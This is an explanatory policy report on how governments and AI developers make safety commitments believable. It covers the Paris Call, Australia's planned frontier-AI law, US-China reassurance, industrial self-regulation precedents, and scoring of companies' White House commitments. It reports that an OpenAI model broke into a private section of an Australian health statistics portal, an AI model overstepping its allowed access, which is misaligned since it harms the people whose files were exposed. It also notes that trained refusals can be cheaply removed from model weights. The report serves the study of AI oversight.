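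Regulating AI can be cheap for a government because companies bear most of the cost. A strict law is therefore better evidence of a government's priorities when it regulates domestic companies. Australia's planned rules would mainly affect American developers. If Congress passed the same rules, they would burden companies that bring the United States tax revenue, jobs and military advantage, so foreign observers would have more reason to believe that the United States cared about safety.

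Governments are also harder to inspect than companies. A regulator can order a company to open its records, but no foreign official can order the Pentagon or the Chinese army to do so. When the US government promises that American AI will be safe, other governments have to judge whether the companies will comply and whether the US government will keep requiring them to.

### Why governments sign, and why they refuse

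Governments can sign or refuse the same text for different reasons. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 61 countries, including China, France, Germany and India, signed a declaration that the United States and Britain did not sign. Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* reports that the American vice-president, JD Vance, argued that AI could bring a new industrial revolution, but not if governments stopped its creators from taking risks. Britain had almost the opposite complaint. Its spokesperson said the declaration did too little on "harder questions around national security", according to The Standard.

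American reluctance makes some sense because most frontier developers are American. The US government can ask them for information directly, so it has less need of an international agreement to get it. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has testing agreements with several of them. Vance also said that the administration meant to keep the country's lead in AI. An official who fears losing that lead to China will see a rule that slows only American companies as dangerous.

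China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who spoke of promoting development, safeguarding security and sharing achievements, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). China gave up little by signing, since the declaration was not binding, and it looked cooperative when the United States did not sign. The offer to share also appeals to countries without a frontier developer. China would probably be more cautious about a binding limit. Binding rules can help a country that is behind if they slow the leader, but they hurt it if they keep every country in its current position.

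The European Union's strongest asset is its market. The Logic reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the summit that AI "needs the confidence of people and has to be safe" and promoted the AI Act as a single set of rules across the member states. A company that wants European customers has to follow those rules, and may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to run two systems. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, and it gives the EU influence over an industry whose largest companies are elsewhere. European leaders also want the industry's money, and President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to offer France as a site for data centres.

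Middle powers such as Canada, Australia and Norway have neither the leading companies nor a market the size of Europe's, and they often talk about sovereignty instead. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said his country was "not waiting for the future of AI to be decided somewhere else", Global News reported. In July 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, warned against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies", according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. A shared standard gives these governments a way to influence products they will have to use anyway, and to find out what those products can do.

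Most governments also want their citizens to use AI. Capital Brief's *Federal government unveils AI safety priorities* quotes the Australian government as saying that countries that get safety right will build the trust people and businesses need to adopt the technology. The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly argued in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AI will not spread through the economy if people do not trust it. This motive supports visible safeguards but is a weaker reason to guard against dangers the public has never heard of.

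### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Macron brought together about fifty political leaders, company executives and researchers, many by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the first signatories: the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway; four civil society organisations; and Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

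The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but their governments do not appear on that list. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the list of participants included no official EU representative, although the EU writes rules for three of the six governments that signed. Global News counted Japan among the endorsers, but A Haber and Al Bayan did not. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that governments could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

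The signatories took on different duties, which ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad de la IA* (2026) sets out:

- **Developers** promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, build ways to shut them down and strengthen internal oversight.
- **Governments** promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. They also plan secure channels through which whistleblowers can report serious risks.
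- **Both groups** promised a common way to evaluate models for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. They would publish the results that are not sensitive, in a standard format, in a public repository.

The repository may be the most useful of these promises, since outsiders can easily compare results in one format. The others are harder to judge because the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties. A developer that turned evaluators away would lose some reputation, but a government that never opened its whistleblower channel would probably lose less, since few voters would notice. Employees who needed the channel would have to risk their jobs or stay silent. New liability rules could make the company, rather than the victims, pay for an accident, but only after legislatures pass them.

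Canada has a further reason to be lenient. Shortly before signing, its government announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, which also signed. Of the twelve safety frameworks that METR compared, Cohere's had the fewest elements. If Canadian officials found that Cohere had broken its promises, saying so could reduce the value of the government's investment.

The Call can do less without the United States and China, just as the 2018 Paris Call on cyberspace could do less without the main cyber powers. Some leading American companies signed anyway, so outsiders can hold OpenAI and Anthropic to the text, but not Google or Meta.

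### Australia's planned law

The day after the Paris meeting, Australia's government announced that it would write similar duties into law. It had its own grievance against OpenAI, whose model had broken into a section of a government health statistics portal that held private files in June. The company did not alert the government until September, when it emailed a general address that officials checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Albanese described the direct consequences as minor but worried that a similar breach elsewhere might be worse.

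In October a committee with members from both main parties recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training in Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee that the company would support mandatory incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). By then OpenAI had apologised for the breach, and opposing mandatory reporting would have been difficult.

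Under the November plan, every frontier company operating in Australia would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation
- tell the government about incidents rapidly
- publish a safety and security framework
- adapt as the standards change

A new regulator would enforce these duties, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. The government has also agreed to consider criminal penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* explains that one option would make it an offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm. Piper Alderman notes that the government has not yet said which companies count as frontier companies, what counts as an incident or what "rapidly" means.

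Incident reporting shows why such details matter. Suppose a company expects a fine of 50 if the regulator discovers an incident it has hidden, and puts the chance of discovery at 20%. Hiding the incident then costs it 10 on average. The company will keep quiet if reporting leads to a fine of 15, but will report if the only burden is paperwork and embarrassment equivalent to a fine of 2. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee's final report recommends that regulators be barred from using the information in a mandatory report to impose a penalty, though they could still investigate independently and punish what they found. The government's announcement did not mention such protection, but the government has accepted a separate recommendation to explore it.

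Australia is also a fairly small market, so a developer might prefer to leave it. If an evaluation costs 10 and Australian sales are worth 6, the company loses money by staying. If four countries of that size accept the same evaluation, it can earn 24 for the same 10. The committee's final report suggests a similar arrangement, in which developers that train their models abroad could meet the requirement for embedded evaluators through the network of AI safety institutes. A shared standard would give Australia bargaining power it does not have alone.

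Albanese expects to introduce the legislation in early 2027. Once it is in force, companies that break it will face penalties. Until then, a broken promise would hurt Albanese, who called Australia "a first mover" and said that AI needs a "social licence", meaning public acceptance. If he weakens the legislation, some voters may object, but he may also please investors. Australia has promoted itself as a place to build data centres, and OpenAI is involved in a very large one outside Sydney.

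### Britain, the G20 and the AI safety institutes

Britain has no law on frontier AI and instead seeks influence through its AI Security Institute, which has a reputation for testing models well. At the Paris meeting, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the institute's expertise to other countries and said he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. On 3 December, his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in Delhi that Britain would work with India and others on technical standards for keeping AI under human control, Asianet Newsable reported.

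An institute earns this standing by supplying what other governments cannot easily produce. Few governments employ people who can test whether a model helps someone plan a cyberattack, and fewer have early access to the models. A government that relies on the institute's tests will often adopt its definitions too, so the institute can shape a standard without formal authority over it. The signatories of the Paris Call intend to build on the work of an international network of institutes. Staffing is difficult for any country that wants to copy Britain. Prins Ralson, head of the Australian Computer Society, asked of his government's plan, "Where are those people in the plan?"

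*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that institutes suit this work because they combine technical staff with a government mandate and can bring national experts together. It proposes three models for their part in it:

| Model | Who takes part | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | The ten countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI safety in 2024 | Members already cooperate and can move quickly | It leaves out China |
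| United States and China | Both powers, with other Seoul signatories | It covers nearly all frontier developers | Each side may fear revealing what its tests can detect |
| Globally inclusive | Any country | Countries that only use AI get a say | Agreement is slow and may be vague |

The paper treats the three models as compatible tracks that the institutes would keep consistent with one another. Events in 2026 loosely followed all three. The Paris Call resembles the Seoul group without the United States, and Washington and Beijing have begun their own talks. Britain's G20 plan falls between the second and third models, since the G20 includes the United States, China and India but leaves out most countries.

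The British institute depends on companies to give it access voluntarily. A company that disliked its conclusions could withhold the next model, which gives the institute some reason to be tactful. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the parliamentary committee report *Guardrails for growth* calls for a separate regulator that could demand independent verification, pause high-risk training and block deployment. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and the institute would supply the evidence. Separating testing from regulation may help the institute, since engineers are likely to talk more freely to a tester that cannot fine them.

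G20 declarations are not binding, and nobody would lose much if Britain's G20 plans came to nothing. Burnham would suffer mainly embarrassment. Passing the committee's proposed law first would make the plans more believable, because Britain would be asking others to accept rules it had already imposed on companies it wants to attract. Britain also has a commercial interest. The committee thinks the country's testing expertise could become the basis of an export industry, and British testers would profit if other countries adopted British methods.

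### Washington's changes of course

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House accord on internal controls and independent audits. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord also calls for a board committee and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee the arrangement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

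A company that broke the agreement could lose President Trump's goodwill, which matters to a business that sells to federal agencies. But this penalty depends on his judgement. He could overlook a breach by a company he favoured, or punish one that had complied but criticised him. The White House promised little that anyone could hold it to. If the auditors missed a dangerous model, the harm would fall on the company's customers and the public, at home and abroad.

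The accord was also a change of direction for an administration whose vice-president had warned in Paris against restraining developers. According to AFP's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), the United States had joined China and dozens of other countries in a declaration at a Delhi summit in February 2026; it called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, and critics found it too generic. In November the United States sent a cabinet member to the Paris meeting but did not sign the Call.

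These shifts make it risky for other governments to plan around American policy. Suppose adapting its rules to an American standard costs a country 3, and brings a benefit of 5 if Washington keeps the standard and nothing if Washington drops it. The country should adapt only if it thinks Washington is more than 60% likely to keep the standard. After the reversal of 2025, a cautious official might well put the chance lower, even if the current administration means what it says.

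American policy has arguably been steadier than this suggests. The administration has signed texts that commit it to little and avoided more specific ones, and a voluntary accord fits that pattern. Its technical agency has also kept testing models despite a change of name and a change of president. Foreign governments that want a lasting partner may do better to build ties with the agency's staff than to rely on declarations, although those staff depend on Congress for money and on the White House for their mandate.

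### Making restraint believable between the United States and China

On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

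If one government hid an accident, the other might be unprepared when the same failure spread to its own networks, or might mistake a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. The government that hid it would face consequences only if the other found out and stopped sharing information in return. Developers are in the same repeated game with one another, but governments have no regulator to step in when cooperation breaks down.

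The two governments must also deal with a larger fear. American companies might build AI so capable that the United States could overpower any rival and stay dominant indefinitely, which strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest doubt that this is technically possible, but a rival that thought otherwise might attack first to prevent it. They ask how the United States could show that it would not use such an advantage to threaten another country's survival. Keeping AI in private hands would not be enough. After DeepMind, a Google company, built a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American state power.

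Their model shows why reassurance is so difficult. Suppose each side would lose 5 in a war now. If the United States dominated its rival later, the rival would lose 20, while the United States would gain 20 if it were aggressive and nothing if it were restrained. The rival does better to attack now if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 25%, because a 25% chance of losing 20 is an expected loss of 5, the same as the loss from war.

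Suppose the United States spends 8 on a gesture of goodwill that it can never recover. An aggressive United States would make the same gesture, because it would still come out 12 ahead after dominating its rival, but would face a war and lose 5 without it. The rival therefore learns nothing from the gesture. In Quek's terms, this rules out both sunk and installment costs. A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its word can work if it is at least 20. The rival still could not tell which kind of government it was facing, but it would not need to, because an aggressive one would keep the promise too.

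Such penalties are hard to find. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gains from it. Other governments usually punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate later, which would not trouble a country that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest also expect powerful AI to make the United States so rich that a deposit which looks enormous today might later seem trivial. A future president may also have different aims.

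The rival's uncertainty makes the problem easier. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, an 80% chance that the United States will get it first. If the rival has reason to attack only when the overall risk is above 25%, it must also think the United States is more than 62.5% likely to use the advantage (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.25). Fairly weak measures could keep its estimate below 62.5%.

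Patell and Guest propose combining several such measures. Regular diplomacy is easy and proves little, but it lets governments renew assurances as leaders change and negotiate stronger ones. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, which describe how they want their models to behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could insist that the president consult it before a first strike, and close the exceptions that let the White House withhold news of covert operations from most members. It could also limit secrecy around weapons developed with AI, although new rules for such weapons might convince a rival that they already exist.

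They also discuss three mechanisms that no government is likely to accept soon:

- **Escrow.** The United States would keep a large number of AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. This is a reducible cost that the United States would go on recovering for as long as it behaved.
- **Active shields.** These are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Both sides would have a reason to deceive the sensors, one to unlock its own weapons and the other to keep its enemy's locked.
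- **Automatic degradation.** A first strike would trigger the loss of important American assets, such as power to military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a milder version, in which UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm could be disastrous.

Any promise about what AI systems can or will do also needs verification. Inspectors would have to show that the systems they know about could not or would not help to overpower another country. The testing methods are immature, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals, so testing one copy proves little about another. Inspectors would also have to show that no other such system existed, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States to rule out secret data centres. They would have to repeat this work for each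 new generation of models, and watch for weapons that scientists had designed with AI but that could work without it.

AI safety institutes can help with the tests, and American and Chinese evaluators could begin by agreeing on how to measure a dangerous capability. But an institute tests only the models it receives. To rule out hidden models, each government would have to let the other monitor its data centres. Patell and Guest note that the more a country reveals about how it builds AI, the more it may help its rival catch up.

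## Did shared safety standards work in other industries?

Companies and governments have tried shared standards for AI for only a few years, but other dangerous industries have tried them for decades. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only where people see an industry as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. AI developers now face much the same distrust.

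A safety scheme can look successful even if it changes nothing. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) cites an American scheme whose member workplaces have injury rates about 50% below their industry averages. But the government admits only workplaces that already have low injury rates. Researchers therefore need to compare members with similar workplaces that did not join, and to account for differences that existed before anyone joined.

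### Responsible Care and toxic releases

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with an unfavourable opinion of the chemical industry rose from 40% in 1980 to 58% in 1990. In 1989, the industry's main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes that all its members had to adopt.

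The codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. A company had to work on reducing its waste, for instance, but it decided by how much, and a plan to save office paper could count. Each company also assessed its own progress. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) identified collective-action problems in the programme early on.

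King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American factories report their emissions, and followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much each plant would normally emit given its size and line of business, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

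The companies that joined were larger and better known than the others, but they were also dirtier than similar companies. This is the opposite of the signalling model, in which outsiders can learn something from adoption because careful companies are the ones that adopt.

After 1990, companies outside the programme sped up their yearly emissions cuts by about 11 percentage points, while members sped theirs up by less than 2. When King and Lenox repeated the calculation plant by plant, the increases were about 13 points for non-members and 6 for members. Members also improved more slowly relative to their sectors, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for permanent differences between companies. The study is therefore good evidence that membership did not speed up cuts in toxic releases, and weaker evidence that it slowed them.

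Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in those years. The association could truthfully have advertised that fall, and a reader without figures for non-members would probably have credited Responsible Care. The programme may have deserved some of the credit if it drew the attention of campaigners and regulators to companies that had not joined.

A company that struggles to cut pollution may join such a programme for advice or protection, and its slow progress will make the programme look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed this by looking at each company's other plants. If political pressure over a plant in New Jersey leads Dow Chemical to join, Dow's plant in Louisiana joins too, even though nothing there has changed. Comparing plants like the Louisiana one with similar plants outside the programme gives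 a fairer estimate of the programme's effect.

The study followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership did not reduce pollution per employee. In several versions of the calculation, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7–9%. Average air pollution by this measure was falling by about 6% a year, so the increase offset roughly a year of that decline.

Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) applied a similar method to 2,963 plants and found fewer accidents among participants. One plausible reason is that an explosion can destroy a company's own plant, so managers have more to gain from learning to prevent one than from reducing routine emissions.

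### What the programme did for reputations

Companies joined partly to protect themselves from each other's disasters. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured that danger through share prices. They collected 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal because it was so extreme. Using a sample of 735 companies with chemical operations, they tracked how the other companies' shares moved over the five days after each accident.

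Before Bhopal, an accident reduced the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3% on average. Between Bhopal and the launch of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1%, and after the launch it was negligible.

A 1.1% loss at each rival can add up to far more than the loss at the company at fault. Suppose ten companies are each worth $10 billion, and an accident costs the company at fault 1.4% of its value, roughly the average in the study, and the other nine 1.1% each. The company at fault loses $140 million, and its rivals lose $990 million in total. A precaution that removed a 1% yearly chance of such an accident would be worth $1.4 million a year to the company that took it and $11.3 million a year to the whole industry. If the precaution cost $5 million a year, no company would pay for it alone, but all ten would gain from a rule that made each of them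 do so. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) makes the same general point, that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails.

Barnett and King found that accidents at member companies did less damage than before to other companies' share prices. Members were no better protected than non-members when another company had an accident, so a company could get much of the benefit without joining.

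Barnett and King think the likely reason is that members told people more. They gave thousands of plant tours, warned neighbours about the risks and helped one another respond to emergencies. But the study did not measure this outreach directly. Fading memories of Bhopal do not seem to explain the recovery, since the number of days since the disaster had no significant effect in the analysis. With only one disaster and one programme to study, it is hard to rule out other changes around 1990 as the cause.

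Accidents at member companies alarmed investors less, while the same companies cut toxic releases no faster than non-members. The investors may well have been right, because if plant tours and advertising made new regulation less likely, an accident would cost other companies less. But membership gave people living near a plant no reason to believe it was cutting pollution faster than its competitors. The programme improved the industry's reputation on pollution without making it more credible, though members may have earned some of the trust they gained on accidents.

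King and Lenox compare the chemical industry with a community of fishermen. Fishermen who overfish lose their own livelihood, so they need an agreement that protects the fish. But chemical companies wanted to protect a shared reputation, and a trade association can do that by improving the industry's image instead of reducing its pollution.

The association later tightened its rules, requiring every member to obtain independent certification from 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The unflattering research seems to have contributed. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox directly helped the programme "achieve its promise".

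### Nuclear inspectors with a regulator behind them

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, and confusing instrument readings led the operators to misjudge what was happening. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), operators had grown used to handling small faults informally, without reporting them, so warnings never reached the people who could have acted on them.

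Later that year the American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Barnett and King quote its founding chairman as saying, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

INPO inspects each plant about every two years with a team that includes staff from other companies' plants. The team watches operators at work, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO does not publish the grades, but it shares them privately with the industry's chief executives, who do not want to have the worst plant. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums, because the insurer that the utilities jointly own considers the grades when it sets them.

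The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant that INPO fails to improve. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant by 2000, and the commission ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO relied on a regulator that already existed, although Arbel uses it as an example of safety culture that came before regulation. Arbel may be right about particular norms.

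American reactors had far fewer unplanned shutdowns in the 1990s than in the early 1980s, and Rees considers the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) highly successful. But nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries, nearly every company tends to join such a programme at the same time, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident, and operators gained experience.

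INPO had an easier task than the chemical association in one respect. Most utilities then had regulated prices and a captive local market, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers to other utilities.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its plant grades confidential. Operators may speak more openly to inspectors if a bad result will not appear in the newspapers, but confidentiality also limits who can benefit from the grades. INPO can give the regulator, the insurer and other utilities good reason to trust a plant, but nearby residents cannot see the grades and have to trust INPO's judgment.

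### ISO 14001 and the idea of a club

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management, first published in 1996. Like Responsible Care, it sets no limits on pollution. A site must identify its effects on the environment, commit to obeying the law, set its own targets and check its progress. To receive a certificate, it must also satisfy an auditor from outside the company, whereas Responsible Care had no outside auditors in the 1990s.

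The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash describe the standard as a club. Only companies that join share its good reputation, and one member can benefit from it without leaving less for the others. But a member can also free ride by keeping the certificate and neglecting the work it requires. If enough members do this, customers and regulators stop thinking well of any member, including those that did the work.

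In two 2005 studies, Potoski and Prakash compared certified and uncertified sites among more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act classes as major sources of pollution. Certified sites spent less time out of compliance with the law and cut their emissions more. The researchers allowed for the possibility that better-run sites were more likely to seek certification. They considered the standard's enforcement weak because companies did not have to publish their audit results, but it seems to have been enough to limit free riding.

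The contrast with Responsible Care suggests that outside audits matter, but the two programmes differ in other ways. A company can certify a single site, and some large customers ask their suppliers for a certificate, so a certified site can win business that an uncertified one cannot. Much of the benefit of Responsible Care, by contrast, went to the whole industry.

Certification also creates a conflict of interest, because the company pays the auditor. An auditor who is too strict may lose the client to a more lenient competitor, so someone has to oversee the auditors.

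### Boeing's part in approving its own aircraft

Aviation has a regulator that can keep a product off the market, but the regulator relies heavily on manufacturers to check their own work. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data.

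Boeing had chosen to modify the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, partly so that airlines could avoid expensive simulator training. MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. During development, Boeing gave it more authority and let it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable at the time.

Boeing employees acting as representatives of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did much of the safety analysis and certification. Some FAA engineers objected, but their managers overruled them, according to a congressional investigation. According to Barkett and colleagues, decades of generally successful cooperation had led the FAA to rely on trust when it should have checked the work.

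Delegation is not always a mistake. A manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone in government, and flying became much safer during decades when the FAA delegated some of its work. Worldwide deaths from civil aviation crashes fell from around 3,200 in 1972 to about 400 in a typical recent year. Barkett and colleagues also chose their cases from well-documented disasters, so the cases can show how delegation fails but not how often.

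### What the successful programmes had in common

| | Who checked compliance | Penalty for falling short | Regulator's role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Each company checked itself | Expulsion, in theory | None in the programme itself | No faster cuts in toxic releases, but fewer accidents |
| INPO | Inspectors, including staff from rival plants | Embarrassment, higher premiums, referral to the regulator | Could close a plant | Large improvement, but the cause is uncertain |
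| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors paid by the company | Loss of the certificate | Enforced environmental law separately | Better legal compliance and lower emissions |
| 737 MAX certification | Largely Boeing's own staff | Refusal of approval | Had delegated much of the checking | Two fatal crashes |

In his article for the Tuck School, King writes that effective programmes have pressure from regulators or campaign groups, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum in which members can change the rules. INPO had the first two. The chemical industry in the 1990s faced pressure but had no impartial checks, and the FAA let Boeing do much of its own checking.

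Companies also need a reason to adopt shared safety standards, and they have one when an accident at one company hurts the others. But that reason was not enough to make chemical companies reduce their toxic releases.

### Would the same conditions work for AI?

Outside audits may be the hardest condition to meet. King and Lenox say their study covered one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and would be almost impossible to repeat in many other industries. AI has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory. An ISO auditor compares a site with a text that rarely changes, and a nuclear inspector can draw on decades of experience with similar reactors. An AI auditor has to judge a new kind of system with tests that experts still dispute.

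AI also changes much faster. A reactor has changed little when inspectors return two years later, but a developer may have replaced its best model several times by then. A certificate that lasts for years would soon describe models no longer in use. Auditors would have to examine each important new model, and the standard would need frequent revision, so King's forum for changing the rules matters more for AI than it did for older industries.

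Barkett and colleagues compare frontier safety frameworks, which developers write, apply and enforce themselves, with Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft. They add that people learn to evaluate frontier models mostly by building them, so outsiders fall further behind each year. The comparison is a little harsh, because passengers on a 737 MAX could reasonably assume that the government had checked it, while few people mistake a company's own framework for government approval. The comparison will become more accurate if legislators require frameworks but let developers judge their own compliance.

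The small number of frontier developers is partly an advantage. Like the nuclear utilities, they can watch each other closely and negotiate directly. But an industry body that expelled a leading developer would lose its influence over some of the most dangerous models. FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, avoids part of this problem because it can fine members as well as expel them. Large chemical companies could press their suppliers to comply, but frontier developers mostly compete for the same customers, so they have less leverage over each other and more to lose than the utilities did by sharing what they know.

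No American agency can yet keep a frontier model off the market the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can keep a reactor shut. Even if Congress gave an agency that power, rivalry with China would make the threat to use it less believable. Officials might fear that stopping the best American model would give a foreign government an advantage, which closing a reactor does not. Suppose a shutdown would cost a developer $100 million and compliance would cost $10 million. The developer will comply if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is 30%, but not if it expects officials to back down and thinks the chance is 5%.

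Rival states can cooperate on safety. In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators to review each other's plants. But inspecting how a company trains its best AI model would reveal more of military value than visiting a civilian power station, which reveals little.

A shared fate is easier to find in AI, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. A company might still gain from a rival's accident by winning the rival's customers, but evidence from the car industry suggests that it should not count on this. Barnett and King cite a study in which General Motors lost more market value after a recall by Ford or Chrysler than the recalling company did.

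AI developers could respond to this danger as chemical companies did, by reassuring people faster than they reduce the risk. They may also not get the chance to reform after an accident. The chemical and nuclear industries each did so after an accident that investigators could reconstruct, but Barkett and colleagues warn that a large enough AI failure might be impossible to recover from or too poorly understood to learn from.

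King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because factories had begun reporting their emissions two years before the program started. If AI developers reported incidents in a common format before adopting a new standard, researchers could at least see whether each company's record improved afterwards. But researchers would have perhaps a dozen companies to study instead of 1,500, and if all of them joined at once, the standard's effect would be as hard to measure as INPO's.

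## Have AI companies kept their commitments, and how can outsiders tell?

AI developers do not yet report incidents in a common format, but they have made enough public promises for researchers to start scoring how well companies keep them. The most detailed assessment covers the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023.

### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed eight voluntary commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have staff and outsiders test their models for dangerous behaviour, to protect model weights, to reward people who report flaws and to publish their models' capabilities and limitations.

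*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point only if, by the end of 2024, it had itself published evidence that it did what the indicator described. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (76%). The whole team settled the rest.

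The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), and Apple came last with 13.3%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September signatories 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments more closely matched what the July signatories were already doing.

Signing early, belonging to the Frontier Model Forum and having the money to employ people who write safety reports nearly always go together in this sample, so their effects are hard to separate. Six of the seven early signatories are also the six companies that belonged to the Forum at the end of 2024, and they averaged 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the study also cannot show whether the commitments changed what they did.

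Some points were easy to earn. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them make no such models and so had nothing to mark. All sixteen got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the American AI safety institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. The White House had not specified what protecting children required, so Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step.

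The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be correct, because the other five companies scored at most 66.7% each, so the average for all sixteen cannot exceed 20.8%.

### What a disclosure score misses

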